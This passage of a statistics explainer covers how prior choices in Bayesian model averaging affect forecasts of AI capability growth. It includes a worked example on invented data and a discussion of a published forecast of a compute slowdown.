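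Giving every model the same prior probability implies a belief that about half the candidate predictors matter, and that belief gets firmer as the number of candidates grows. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) gives the example of a search through a million genes for those linked to a disease. Equal model probabilities put about 95% of the prior on there being between 499,000 and 501,000 such genes, a range no geneticist would believe. In a real study of 4,088 genes, this prior left most posterior inclusion probabilities near their prior value of 0.5.

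A second rule fixes the expected number of predictors, $m$. Each predictor then enters independently with probability $w = m/K$, so a model with $k_j$ predictors has the prior

$$P(M_j) = w^{k_j}(1-w)^{K-k_j}$$

Sala-i-Martin and colleagues used this rule to turn their expectation of seven predictors out of 67 into a prior. Steel finds little justification for the number seven, which may come from computing limits in earlier work. The rule also concentrates the prior tightly around the expected number of predictors. With $m = 7$ and $K = 67$, the chance of 15 or more predictors is about 0.3%.

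Ley and Steel (2008), in *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging*, recommend treating $w$ as unknown too. They give it a beta distribution, which covers the values between zero and one, with parameters 1 and $b = (K-m)/m$. The distribution is flat when $m$ is half of $K$ and leans towards small values of $w$ when $m$ is smaller. Averaging over $w$ produces the beta-binomial prior:

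$$P(M_j) = \frac{b\;\Gamma(1+k_j)\;\Gamma(b+K-k_j)}{\Gamma(1+b+K)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The analyst still chooses only $m$, but the prior is much less sure of it. In the case with 67 candidates and an expected size of seven, the chance of 15 or more predictors rises to about 13%.

The rules look like this for six candidate predictors:

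| Number of predictors in the model | All models equal | Fixed, $m=2$ | Beta-binomial, $m=2$ | Beta-binomial, $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 8.8% | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 26.3% | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 21.9% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 14.3% |

The main attraction of the beta-binomial prior is that a poor guess at $m$ does less harm. With the same 67 candidates, the prior odds under the fixed rule favour a particular 10-predictor model over a particular 20-predictor model by about two billion to one if $m$ is 7, but favour the larger model by about 48,000 to one if $m$ is 50. Under the beta-binomial prior, they favour the smaller model in both cases, by about 900,000 to one and 200,000 to one respectively.

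A flat distribution for $w$ also guards against false discoveries when an analyst tries many predictors. The prior odds against adding a particular second predictor to a one-predictor model are then 2.5 to 1 with six candidates and 14.5 to 1 with 30. A forecaster who adds two dozen speculative variables therefore needs stronger evidence for each of them. A fixed $w$ makes no such adjustment. In the study of 4,088 genes, the flat distribution gave one gene an inclusion probability of 0.97 and put 97% of the genes below 0.005.

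Berger and colleagues object that the flat version gives the model with every predictor the same prior probability as the model with none. In a study of infant obesity with 47 candidate variables, the full model was the most probable. They think its large prior caused this, since nobody working on obesity would expect all 47 variables to matter. Setting the expected size to a third of the candidates, as in the $m=2$ column above, reduces the problem, but the model with all six predictors is still three times as probable as any particular model with five. Another of their proposals spreads $w$ evenly between zero and slightly more than one half, and under that prior no model is more probable than a smaller one.

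A prior can favour small models too strongly. Steel cites a study in which Giannone and co-authors analysed several economic datasets and found that priors that forced models to be very small made predictions worse.

With six candidate predictors, the choice of prior makes only a modest difference. A model with no predictors fits AI progress so badly that its prior hardly matters, and the important comparisons are between models like "compute" and "compute and release date". The prior odds in favour of the smaller model are 1 to 1 with equal probabilities, 2 to 1 with the fixed rule, and 3 to 1 or 2.5 to 1 with the beta-binomial versions. A forecaster can easily run all four priors. The choice matters more if the list grows to 30 variables, as it might once each theory has several measures.

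### Giving each theory a fair chance

A longer list also worsens the imbalance between theories with many proxies and theories with few. If every predictor has a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, a theory with five proxies has a prior probability of $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%, of being represented in the model, compared with 50% for a theory with one proxy.

The beta-binomial prior doesn't solve this. With a flat distribution for $w$, the five-proxy theory has an 83% chance of being represented and the one-proxy theory 50%. The forecaster has to set the prior for whole theories. If a theory should have probability $q$ and has $s$ proxies that enter independently, each proxy needs a prior inclusion probability of

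$$p = 1-(1-q)^{1/s}$$

Suppose a theory has $s = 5$ proxies, each included independently with the same prior probability. For the theory to have a prior probability of $q = 0.5$ of being represented by at least one proxy, each proxy's inclusion probability must be about 0.13. When the theory is represented, the model includes just one of its proxies about three times in four.

Alternatively, the forecaster can build the prior as a tree, an idea that Ley and Steel trace to Brock, Durlauf and West. The first branch gives the theory a 0.5 probability of mattering. The second divides that 0.5 evenly among the 31 ways of including at least one of the five proxies, so each proxy has an inclusion probability of about 0.26. The theory has the same chance as before, but models with two or three of its proxies get much more prior probability. This makes sense if the proxies measure different parts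 of the theory, such as the number of researchers and the compute they have for experiments. The independent prior suits proxies that are rival measurements of the same thing.

Whichever prior the forecaster uses, they should also report, for each theory, the total posterior probability of all models that contain at least one of its proxies. Proxies for the same theory can split the probability between them, so each can have a low inclusion probability even when the total is high.

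A dilution prior reduces the prior probability of models that closely resemble one another, so that a group of near-identical models doesn't get more weight than one distinct model. One kind multiplies a model's prior by the determinant of the correlation matrix of its predictors. For two predictors with correlation $r$, the determinant is $1-r^2$. A model whose two predictors are measures of compute with a correlation of 0.99 would keep about 2% of its original weight before the analyst rescales all the weights to sum to one, whereas a model with two uncorrelated predictors would keep all of it.

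Applying this adjustment to every predictor can cause trouble in AI data. Compute and release date represent different theories, but if their correlation is 0.95, the determinant would cut the weight of the model that contains both by a factor of ten. Applying the adjustment only among proxies for a single theory is safer.

In *Are Any Growth Theories Robust?* (2008), Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan carried out this kind of analysis for economic growth. According to Steel, their prior was uniform over theories instead of over individual models, with an adjustment for collinearity. They then averaged estimates from two-stage least squares, weighting them by approximate posterior model probabilities. Two-stage least squares is used when the outcome may also influence the predictor, and it uses only the part of the predictor that some outside variable can explain. Steel quotes them as saying that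 such hybrids of Bayesian and classical methods are controversial, and that they treated the probabilities simply as relative weights. AI forecasters may need a similar hybrid if AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

Durlauf and colleagues found little evidence that fundamental theories, which attribute growth to deep causes such as geography and institutions, explain much of aggregate growth. They found strong evidence for effects of macroeconomic policy and for regional differences that no theory in the set explained. They concluded that cross-country regressions have limited ability to decide between growth theories. By contrast, the BMA studies mentioned earlier found geography, trade and institutions all important, so averaging over models has not brought growth economists to a single answer. In AI data, developer indicators could absorb unexplained differences much as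 regional indicators did in the growth data.

Theory-level priors depend on how the analyst divides explanations into theories. If algorithms count as one theory with a prior of 50%, splitting them into shared algorithmic progress and developer know-how, each with an independent prior of 50%, raises the chance that at least one matters to 75%. No way of counting theories is neutral, so repeating the analysis with another reasonable grouping is worthwhile.

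Changing the prior is likely to change the inclusion probabilities more than the forecasts. Steel describes how Moser and Hofmarcher compared three priors on data about growth in Africa: a uniform prior, a dilution prior, and a prior that allowed interactions only alongside both of their component variables. The three predicted about equally well but gave very different inclusion probabilities. Their similar predictive performance is reassuring for forecasts under conditions like those of the past, but less so for forecasts of a slowdown in compute.

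### How loose to make the coefficient prior

The second kind of prior concerns the size of the effects. Most applied work uses the g-prior, which centres a model's coefficients on zero and needs only one number, $g$, to set their spread. With a single predictor $x$, it is

$$\beta \sim N\!\left(0,\; \frac{g\,\sigma^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The fraction without $g$ is the squared standard error of an ordinary regression estimate, so the prior's standard deviation is $\sqrt g$ standard errors. A larger $g$ makes a looser prior. Some papers, including Ley and Steel's, write $g$ for the inverse of this quantity, so that their $1/n$ corresponds to $n$ here and a larger value means a tighter prior.

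The g-prior has the convenient property that the marginal likelihood has an exact formula. For a model with $k$ predictors, $n$ observations and a share of explained variation $R^2$, the Bayes factor against the empty model is

$$B = \frac{(1+g)^{(n-1-k)/2}}{\left[1+g(1-R^2)\right]^{(n-1)/2}}$$

Suppose a forecaster has 40 AI systems, and log compute on its own explains 20% of the variation in their capability. The formula with $n=40$, $k=1$ and $R^2=0.20$ gives very different answers depending on $g$:

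| $g$ | Typical effect that the prior expects | Bayes factor for including compute | Posterior inclusion probability, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| 8.5 | 0.46 | 15.2 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 158 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The second column gives the prior's standard deviation for the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in log compute, measured in standard deviations of the error. The estimated effect in this example is 0.5. With the same data, the odds are about 11 to 1 for including compute at $g=40$ but slightly against it at $g=10{,}000$.

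A very loose prior can put a model at a disadvantage when models are compared, though it works well enough within a single model. People often choose one to be neutral, because it seems to rule nothing out. With $g=10{,}000$, the prior puts most of its probability on effects many times larger than the noise. The model therefore gave little probability to the actual effect of 0.5, and its marginal likelihood is low. The empty model predicted an effect of exactly zero, which was wrong but not very far off.

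As $g$ grows without limit, the Bayes factor favours the empty model whatever the data, which statisticians call the Lindley–Bartlett paradox. In the example, a standard significance test would reject a zero effect with a p-value of about 0.004, while BMA with $g=10{,}000$ leans towards leaving compute out. For the same reason, an analyst can't use a completely flat prior for the coefficients. A flat prior has no finite total, so its scale is arbitrary, and this arbitrary scale multiplies the marginal likelihood of some models but not others. The constant and the error variance can have flat priors because they appear in every model, so the arbitrary factor cancels.

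### Default values and hidden priors

*Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (Forte, García-Donato and Steel, 2016) lists the common defaults. The unit information prior sets $g=n$, which gives the prior about as much information as one observation. Another rule sets $g=K^2$, where $K$ is the number of candidate predictors, and the "benchmark" rule takes the larger of the two. The benchmark rule is the default in the software package described in *FBMS* (2025). With 40 AI systems and six candidates, the benchmark rule gives $g=40$. With 20 candidates it gives $g=400$, and the Bayes factor for compute drops from 10.8 to 3.8 even though the compute data are the same.

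Forte and colleagues also compared several software packages and found that they gave very similar results. So when two analyses of the same data disagree, the priors are a more likely cause than the software.

Some methods contain a value of $g$ that the analyst never sees. If $g$ is large, the Bayes factor is roughly $g^{-k/2}(1-R^2)^{-n/2}$. Setting $g$ to about $n$ gives

$$B \approx n^{-k/2}\,(1-R^2)^{-n/2}$$

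This is the weight from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score that rewards fit and penalises model size. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues used the same approximation, since $1-R^2$ is proportional to the sum of squared errors. In the example it gives about 14 to 1, close to the exact 11 to 1 at $g=40$. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues said their approach limits the effect of prior information. Ley and Steel object that leaving the prior implicit doesn't remove its effect, and only gives the analyst a false sense of security.

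The two kinds of prior also interact. With a fixed inclusion probability $w$, adding one predictor multiplies a model's posterior odds by about

$$\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g}}$$

before any credit for better fit. Fernández, Ley and Steel used $w=0.5$ and the benchmark rule, which for the 67-variable growth data means $g=4{,}489$. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues used $w=7/67$ and, in effect, $g=88$. These settings look very different, but the first divides the odds by 67 for each extra predictor and the second by 81. If a model with seven predictors has an $R^2$ of 0.75, an eighth predictor has to raise it to 0.773 under the first and 0.775 under the second to break even.

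The two analyses reported similar inclusion probabilities, but Ley and Steel show that the agreement was "mostly by accident", so it is not evidence that priors matter little in practice. Combining the first study's $w$ with the second's $g$ would divide the odds by only 9, while combining the second's $w$ with the first's $g$ would divide them by 574. A sensitivity check should therefore vary $w$ and $g$ separately as well as together.

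### Letting the data inform $g$

Instead of fixing $g$, an analyst can give it a prior of its own and average over it. The best-known version is the hyper-g prior of Liang and co-authors:

$$p(g) = \frac{a-2}{2}\,(1+g)^{-a/2}$$

with $a$ greater than 2 and usually no more than 4. It is easier to understand through the shrinkage factor $g/(1+g)$, the fraction of the ordinary regression estimate that survives once the prior has pulled it towards zero. With $a=4$, every shrinkage factor between zero and one is equally likely beforehand. With $a=3$, values near one are more likely.

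In the example with 40 AI systems, the Bayes factor for compute is about 6.8 with $a=4$ and 8.3 with $a=3$. The prior covers the whole range of $g$ in the table above, but values that predicted the data badly contribute little to the average. Steel reports that two growth datasets and one on returns to schooling supported values of $g$ between 15 and 50, when the benchmark rule would have set it between 1,190 and 4,489. With a lower $g$, small differences in fit have less effect on the weights, so the results are also less sensitive to data revisions. *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* similarly notes that the hyper-g prior spreads probability more evenly over models when the data are noisy.

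The hyper-g prior on $g$ still requires choosing a value for $a$. As $a$ approaches 2, nearly all the probability moves to enormous values of $g$ and the Lindley–Bartlett paradox returns. Even with unlimited data, the posterior probability of the true model need not approach one under the basic hyper-g prior. A variant that scales $g$ by the number of observations fixes this, as does an older prior by Zellner and Siow. Both are sensible defaults for a forecaster, since moderate changes in their settings affect the results much less than the choice between $g=40$ and $g=10{,}000$.

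### Why more data doesn't settle it

As in most statistical problems, the prior matters less for the coefficients as data accumulate. With 40 systems, the g-prior shrinks the estimated effect of compute by 2.4% at $g=40$ and by almost nothing at $g=10{,}000$, so the two estimates are nearly the same. But the Bayes factors at these two values of $g$ differ by a factor of 14.

The difference arises because a large sample gives a precise estimate of the coefficient, and the marginal likelihood then depends on how much prior probability lay near that estimate. A prior ten times as wide puts about a tenth as much probability there, whatever the sample size. To keep the same two priors for the effect of compute in a larger sample, $g$ has to grow in proportion to $n$, so the two values of $g$ change from 40 and 10,000 to $n$ and $250n$. If $R^2$ stays at 0.20, the ratio of the two Bayes factors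 is still about 14 with 4,000 systems.

More data can still make that factor irrelevant. With 400 AI systems and an $R^2$ of 0.20, the evidence for compute would be around $10^{18}$ to 1 under the tighter prior, and dividing it by 14 would not change the conclusion. But larger datasets also make weaker predictors detectable. A predictor that explains 1.5% of the variation among 400 systems has about even odds of inclusion with $g=n$ and odds of about 16 to 1 against with $g=250n$. The choice of prior may therefore matter little for the strongest drivers of AI progress, but it can still determine whether the model favors including secondary ones, such as a modest contribution from data quality.

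The practical remedy is to compute the results for a range of $g$ and publish the curve. The formula above makes this easy for linear models. For models that take hours to fit, Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*. They compute the Bayes factor once at a reference setting, then fit the model once more with the setting treated as unknown. If the prior for that setting is flat, the Bayes factor at any other value is the reference result multiplied by the ratio of the posterior densities at the two values. The method extends to inclusion probabilities under BMA, though it works best when only a few settings vary.

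### Priors for people who disagree

Bartoš and colleagues regard the prior as part of the hypothesis, so people with different priors are asking different questions and should expect different answers. This reasonably describes the dispute over AI progress. Someone who thinks compute drives almost all progress and someone who credits algorithms may disagree about the prior inclusion probabilities, the plausible size of the effects, or both.

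When forecasters disagree about which predictors matter, their views can be combined into a single prior, but averaging their inclusion probabilities loses information. Suppose one camp gives compute a 90% chance of inclusion and algorithms 10%, another does the reverse, and predictors enter independently in every prior. Averaging gives each predictor 50%, so the model with both gets 25% and so does the model with neither, although each camp gave those models only 9%. It is better to average the camps' probabilities for whole models. This gives 41% to compute alone, 41% to algorithms alone, and 9% to each of the other two models, which preserves the camps' disagreement. After the update, the camp whose favoured models predicted the data better automatically has more influence.

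Running BMA separately for each camp is more transparent because readers can see whether the data have brought the two posteriors together. A reader in one camp can also use its result directly, but a decision-maker in neither camp gets two forecasts and no guidance on how to combine them. The runs should use the same candidate set, since a camp can never learn that it was wrong if it leaves out its rivals' predictors or assigns them a prior of exactly zero or one.

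Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, use a set of priors rather than a single one. Their method finds the lowest and highest posterior probability that any prior in the set can produce, so each predictor has a lower and an upper inclusion probability. They tested it by predicting which of 9,429 small plots in an Alpine valley contained marmot burrows, using six variables such as altitude and slope.

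Three people who know marmots supplied the priors. For slope, one gave a prior inclusion probability of 0.5, another a range from 0.70 to 0.95, and the third a range from 0.05 to 0.10. The midpoint between the lowest and highest values is 0.5, which looks the same as having no opinion. The credal set keeps the full range from 0.05 to 0.95, which shows how much they disagreed.

In this case the data resolved the disagreement, and the inclusion probability of slope was 1.00 under every prior in the set. Standard BMA gave the curvature of the ground an inclusion probability of about 0.02, but when Corani and Mignatti allowed the prior for each variable to be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, the posterior probability for curvature ranged from 0.00 to 0.39. With the experts' narrower prior ranges, the upper end fell to 0.03. Expert knowledge therefore made the result much more precise, even though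 the experts disagreed about several variables.

The method also identified less reliable predictions. Corani and Mignatti trained it on smaller samples of 30 to 1,500 plots and separated the plots where every prior led to the same prediction from those where the prediction depended on the prior. In one version, BMA with equal model probabilities was right more than 90% of the time on the first group but only about 60% of the time on the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The second group made up between 2% and 8% of cases, and earlier work had found such cases hard to spot from BMA's own probabilities.

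Credal averaging can become uninformative if the set of priors is too wide. The version that let all six inclusion probabilities vary separately left more cases undecided than the others, and whether it was the best depended on the value Corani and Mignatti assigned to a "don't know". They also used the BIC approximation, so their ranges reflect disagreement about which variables matter but not about effect sizes. An AI forecaster would need to vary $g$ as well, and with a few dozen AI systems the ranges could be wide. If the range for compute ran from 0.2 to 0.9, the forecaster could publish it with the forecasts at both ends, because a single figure of 0.6 would hide how much of the answer came from the prior.

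## A worked example with three predictors

This example uses an invented dataset of 40 AI systems, in which a capability index has risen by 1.0 a year. The candidate predictors are the logarithm of training compute (C), the release date (T), and a measure of post-training effort (P). A forecaster wants to know how fast the index will rise if compute growth halves.

### Eight models and their weights

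Three predictors give eight models. With 40 observations, the BIC-type weight of a model with $k_j$ predictors is

$$W_j = 40^{-k_j/2}\,(1-R_j^2)^{-20}$$

The model with compute alone has an $R^2$ of 0.80, so the second factor is $0.20^{-20}$, or about 95 trillion. Dividing by the square root of 40 gives a weight of 15.1 trillion. With equal priors, each model's posterior probability is its weight divided by the total, 162.6 trillion.

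| Predictors in the model | $R^2$ | Weight, in trillions | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about $10^{-12}$ | practically 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 15.1 | 0.093 |
| T | 0.81 | 42.1 | 0.259 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.00001 | 0.00000009 |
| C and T | 0.83 | 61.5 | 0.378 |
| C and P | 0.81 | 6.7 | 0.041 |
| T and P | 0.82 | 19.6 | 0.121 |
| C, T and P | 0.835 | 17.7 | 0.109 |

Adding up the probabilities of the models that contain each predictor gives inclusion probabilities of 0.87 for release date, 0.62 for compute and 0.27 for post-training effort. All three started at 0.5, or even odds, and the odds are now about 6.5 to 1 for release date, 1.6 to 1 for compute and 2.7 to 1 against post-training effort.

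Post-training effort alone explains 60% of the variation, which would look like a good result in a paper that tested no other predictor. But a model's weight depends on the 20th power of the unexplained share, so release date alone is about 2.9 million times as probable as post-training effort alone. P also adds little to the model with C and T. It cuts the unexplained variation by only 3%, and with 40 observations an extra predictor has to cut it by about 9% to raise a model's weight.

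The BIC-type weight is an approximation. The exact g-prior formula with $g=40$ gives slightly lower inclusion probabilities of 0.58, 0.83 and 0.25.

### What happens if compute growth halves

The weights describe how well each model fits the past. To get a forecast, the forecaster also has to decide what each model implies if compute growth slows. Suppose that models with T but not C still predict growth of 1.0 a year, because time passes at the same rate. Models with C but not T predict 0.5. Models with both predictors attribute half of past growth to each, so they predict 0.75.

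| Predictors in the model | Posterior probability | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| T but not C | 0.379 | 1.0 |
| C and T | 0.487 | 0.75 |
| C but not T | 0.134 | 0.5 |

The average is

$$0.379\times 1.0 + 0.487\times 0.75 + 0.134\times 0.5 \approx 0.81$$

The average of 0.81 combines a 38% chance that the slowdown has no effect, a 49% chance that growth falls by a quarter and a 13% chance that it falls by half. No single model forecasts 0.81, and someone planning around it would be unprepared for growth falling by half.

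The average growth rate can also mislead when the question is about a date. Suppose a milestone lies 4 points above today's best system. The three groups of models reach it in 4, 5.3 and 8 years, and the weighted average wait is 5.2 years. Dividing 4 points by the average growth rate gives 4.9 years, which is too short, because slow growth lengthens the wait by more than fast growth shortens it. A forecaster should therefore calculate the date under each model before averaging.

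The 0.75 is an assumption, though the invented data roughly support it. The $R^2$ values are consistent with a correlation of about 0.94 between C and T. At that correlation, compute accounts for about 43% of past growth in the fitted model with both predictors, and release date accounts for the rest. That model would forecast 0.78, and the overall average would rise to 0.83. The forecast is also robust to the choice of weight. The exact formula with $g=40$ gives 0.81, as the approximation did, even though all three inclusion probabilities fell.

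With so few candidates, averaging may not be worth the effort. Steel mentions anecdotal evidence that BMA can have larger errors than ordinary least squares when there are few predictors. Using all three predictors would give a forecast of about 0.75, as would the median probability model, which keeps every predictor with an inclusion probability of at least 0.5. Both forecasts are close to the BMA average, but neither gives any weight to the cases where growth stays at 1.0 or drops to 0.5.

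### Two camps, one dataset

Suppose two camps analyse the same 40 systems. The compute camp starts with inclusion probabilities of 0.9 for C and 0.3 each for T and P. The release-date camp starts with 0.9 for T and 0.3 each for C and P. Each camp multiplies each model's weight in the first table by its own prior probability for that model, then rescales the results to sum to one.

| | Equal priors | Compute camp | Release-date camp |
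|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability of C, before and after | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.38 |
| Inclusion probability of T, before and after | 0.50 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.99 |
| Inclusion probability of P, before and after | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.13 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| Forecast growth, before and after | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.91 → 0.90 |

The forecasts labelled "before" leave out the two models that contain neither C nor T, since the scenario assigns them no growth rate.

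After seeing the data, both camps put the chance that neither compute nor release date belongs in the equation at less than one in a million, down from 7%. Both also now think post-training effort is less likely to matter. The compute camp changed its view the most, since it now thinks release date probably belongs in the equation.

The camps still disagree about whether to include compute as well as release date. Among models that contain release date, the data favour including compute by only 1.3 to 1, so each camp roughly keeps its initial opinion. Among models that contain compute, the data favour adding release date by 3.6 to 1. This difference is why the compute camp's forecast moved by 0.08 and the other camp's by only 0.01.

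The gap between the two forecasts shrank from 0.32 to 0.23. The remaining gap exists because the camps assign different probabilities to the same three outcomes. The compute camp gives a 36% chance to growth of 0.5 and a 5% chance to growth of 1.0, while the release-date camp gives them 1% and 62%, respectively. Choosing a single model would make the dispute look sharper than it is. The compute camp's most probable model contains C and T and forecasts 0.75, while the release-date camp's contains only T and forecasts 1.0.

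An outsider who trusted the two camps equally could average their priors over whole models. The data were 1.6 times as probable under the release-date camp's prior as under the compute camp's, so the weight on the release-date camp's prior rises from 50% to 62%, and the combined forecast is 0.82. A ratio of 1.6 is too weak to settle the disagreement between the camps.

### A published forecast of a compute slowdown

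Whitfill and colleagues answer a real version of this question using a single theory, without model averaging. Their theory behaves like the example's compute-only model, since halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

The study starts from two regularities. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the total compute used for research and training also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, $A\times C$, where $C$ here is training compute itself and $A$ is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms. They take their equation for algorithmic progress from the economics of innovation:

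$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is the compute spent on experiments, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help. A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers divide their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions. Everything that raises the time horizon then grows in proportion to total compute, and the forecast reduces to one line:

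$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}\times\text{future compute growth}$$

To estimate the ratio, they reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and converted the dollars into arithmetic operations. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, from press reports in September 2025, and extended the final year's growth rate beyond that. In the resulting projection, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

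The delay is longer for more distant milestones. At 50% reliability, a one-week time horizon comes about two years later than the old trend implies, and a one-month horizon comes four years later. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon comes seven years later. This delay is longer because time horizons at 80% reliability are shorter, so AI systems have further to go when the slowdown begins and cover more of the distance at the slower rate.

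Under the theory, log time horizon rises in a straight line with log compute when algorithms stay fixed. The Llama and Qwen families roughly fit this, apart from some flattening at the top. Part of the flattening may come from Meta's use of the same training text for every size of Llama. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation within families explained by a single slope from 91% to 95%. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97%. Using that curve in the forecast lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so the headline delays are too short if returns to compute do diminish.

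Some of the study's inputs have since changed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion by 2030, and that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion. The second figure may cover more kinds of spending. Even if the increase is real, it may not change the forecast much. The theory depends on growth rates, so a plan 43% larger in every year gives a one-off gain worth about three months of the old trend. A plan that postponed the slowdown would matter more.

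There are physical reasons to expect a slowdown at some point. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer waits for compute at different budgets. Below $30 million, it can rent chips almost immediately. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the developer needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Each further multiplication of the budget therefore tends to take longer.

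### How much depends on tying algorithms to compute

The long delays depend heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows down with compute. The Llama and Qwen test cannot check this assumption, because the algorithms within each family barely differ. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the results would fit any theory in which a given percentage increase in compute always has the same effect.

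The study contains the numbers needed to drop the assumption. An appendix estimates algorithmic progress at 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, or about 3.5-fold. The effect of compute with algorithms held fixed is 0.454, and a seven-month doubling time means that the log of the time horizon grows by 1.19 a year. Compute growth must then be about 1.35, or 3.9-fold a year:

$$1.19 \approx 0.454\times(1.35+1.265)$$

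If compute growth halves and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the bracket falls from 2.62 to 1.94. Time-horizon growth then drops by 26%, compared with 50% in the study.

| Assumption about algorithmic progress | Horizon growth after compute growth halves, as a share of the old rate |
|---|---|
| Depends only on experimental compute | 50% |
| Depends on experimental compute and human staff | 55% |
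| Continues at the old rate | 74% |

These figures are close to those in the invented example, where the model with compute alone gave 0.5 and the model with both predictors gave 0.75. The 74% is uncertain because the 95% interval for algorithmic progress is wide, from 0.667 to 3.614 a year. If compute growth stays at 1.35, the ends of that interval give 67% and 86%.

The effect on dates is larger than it looks from these percentages. Suppose compute follows its old trend until the start of 2028, and the old trend would have produced a one-month time horizon in mid-2029. If algorithms are tied to compute, the milestone slips to mid-2033 when compute growth falls to about 27% of its old rate from then on. If algorithms are not tied to compute, the same compute path leaves time-horizon growth at about 62% of its old rate. The last 18 months of progress then take about 29 months, so the delay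 is roughly one year instead of four.

It is hard to defend the assumption that algorithmic progress is completely independent of compute, though. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Gundlach and colleagues describe a second link, which the study's equation leaves out. They argue that the most valuable innovations save more compute at larger scale, so regular growth in compute may explain more of the measured algorithmic progress than a steady supply of new ideas does. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar view from a review of individual algorithms and tests on a small AI system. The advances it classes as compute-dependent, all of which changed how the network relates the parts of a text to one another, did nothing for the small system or made it slightly worse. Other advances helped at every size tested, so some progress would continue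 if compute growth slowed, but the most important innovations tended to be compute-dependent.

This evidence comes from a period when compute was growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they expected more compute. If compute became scarce for a long time, they might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. The historical link between algorithms and compute would then overstate how much a compute slowdown would harm algorithmic progress.

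Even under the study's own theory, researchers would keep finding improvements if experimental compute stayed at its current level, but more and more slowly. With an illustrative $\beta=1$, algorithmic progress would fall to 44% of its old rate after one year and 21% after three. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this lag because algorithmic progress adjusts within months at recent growth rates. The adjustment takes longer when compute grows slowly, so their forecast somewhat overstates the slowdown in its first years.

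Other researchers leave open how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which examines whether software improvements alone could make AI progress accelerate, attributes a share $s$ of time-horizon growth to software and counts only that share when compute is fixed. Based on the figures from Whitfill and colleagues, $s$ is about 0.48. Under their theory, however, that share would not last, because software progress would fade without more compute.

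Recent data fit poorly with strict proportionality between time-horizon growth and compute growth. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months for time horizons, roughly half the seven months in the study. Under strict proportionality, compute would have to be growing about 14-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold. Otherwise, something else is contributing more than before. One candidate is post-training, since Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning. The faster trend also suggests that the study's dates are too late. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At their doubling rate,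 AI systems would reach a working month of about 167 hours in under ten months, well before the projected compute slowdown.

BMA on past data could not easily settle whether algorithms depend on compute. Release date's inclusion probability of 0.87 in the invented example need not be evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' theory, because release date could be standing in for algorithms that developers found by running ever more experiments. Under that interpretation, the contribution of release date also halves when compute growth halves, and every model with appreciable weight forecasts 0.5. The averaged forecast then falls from 0.81 to 0.5, although the $R^2$ values and posterior probabilities stay the same. A forecaster who is unsure about the link should therefore assign a probability to each interpretation. At even odds, the forecast is about 0.66. The probabilities have to come from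 evidence about how researchers find better algorithms, because the data on the 40 systems contain none.

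## How small differences in data and fit move the weights

In the worked example, release date alone explains 81% of the variation in capability and compute alone explains 80%. That difference of one percentage point makes the release-date model 2.8 times as probable as the compute model. Correcting a few compute figures or repeating some tests could reverse the difference, so a forecaster needs to know how far the weights would then move.

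### Why the weights are so sensitive

For two models with the same number of predictors and the same prior, the BIC-type weights have the ratio

$$\frac{W_1}{W_2}=\left(\frac{\mathrm{SSE}_2}{\mathrm{SSE}_1}\right)^{n/2}$$
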